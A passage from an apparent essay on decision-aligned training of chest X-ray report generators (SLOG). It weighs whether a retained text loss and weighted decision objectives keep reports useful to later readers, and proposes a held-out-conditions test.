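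The main objection to decision alignment is that nobody can list in advance all the decisions a report will inform, and a detail that is unimportant for one may be crucial for another. An emergency physician is rarely the only person to use a chest X-ray report. A surgeon may read it the next day and a family doctor the next month, and a radiologist may compare next year's X-ray with it. SLOG is clearly open to this objection. Banerjee and colleagues write that SLOG encourages a generator to focus on what matters most for the decision, "possibly overlooking less important details".

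SLOG's experiment covered 14 categories, which is broader than a single decision but still leaves gaps. For example, air under the diaphragm can indicate a perforated bowel, which may need urgent surgery. It isn't one of the 14 categories, so the decision term doesn't reward reporting it. The term also doesn't reward reporting the size of a pneumothorax, which a later reader would need to judge whether it had grown.

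The reply is that SLOG keeps the ordinary text loss, so the generator still has to reproduce reports that radiologists wrote for every likely reader. SLOG's BLEU scores also stayed about the same as before tuning. InstructGPT offers some support for this approach. RLHF had made the model worse at several standard language tasks, and Ouyang and colleagues reduced the declines on all of them by mixing in training on the original text data. This worked better than strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model, though the final model was still worse than GPT-3 at translation and two reading tasks.

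A retained text loss protects common phrases much better than rare findings. Suppose 1% of reports mention air under the diaphragm, in a sentence of 10 tokens, and tuning lowers the log-probability of each of those tokens by 1. If the text loss is summed over each report, its average rises by only $0.01 \times 10 \times 1 = 0.1$. With $\lambda = 10$, as for R2Gen, a gain of 0.01 in average predicted quality would offset that increase. With $\lambda = 0.01$, as for R2GenCMN, the increase in text loss would outweigh the same gain, but only because the decision term has little influence. BLEU would probably not reveal the loss of one sentence in every hundred reports.

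Developers could also train on more decisions, with a weight $w_k$ for each:

$$\sum_k w_k\, D_k(r)$$

If the pneumothorax decision has weight $w$ and the heart decision has weight $1 - w$, report B is the better of the two reports whenever $w$ exceeds 0.5. These weights can account for known readers, but unforeseen decisions still have a weight of zero.

Factuality alignment works better for unforeseen readers, because a true statement remains true whoever reads it. But a report can't include every true statement about an X-ray, so someone still has to decide which ones matter. A safer use of decision alignment would be to leave the permanent report alone and tune a separate note for the physician who has to act now. Ouyang and colleagues make a related suggestion for general models, that different groups could steer or fine-tune a model to their own preferences. The physician might read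 only the note, though, and miss something that appears only in the full report.

Developers could measure how much tuning a model for some decisions worsens its reports for others by tuning SLOG on ten of the 14 conditions and evaluating it on the remaining four. This would not require new readers. If the reports were worse for those four conditions than after ordinary fine-tuning, the text loss would not be enough to keep reports useful to later readers.
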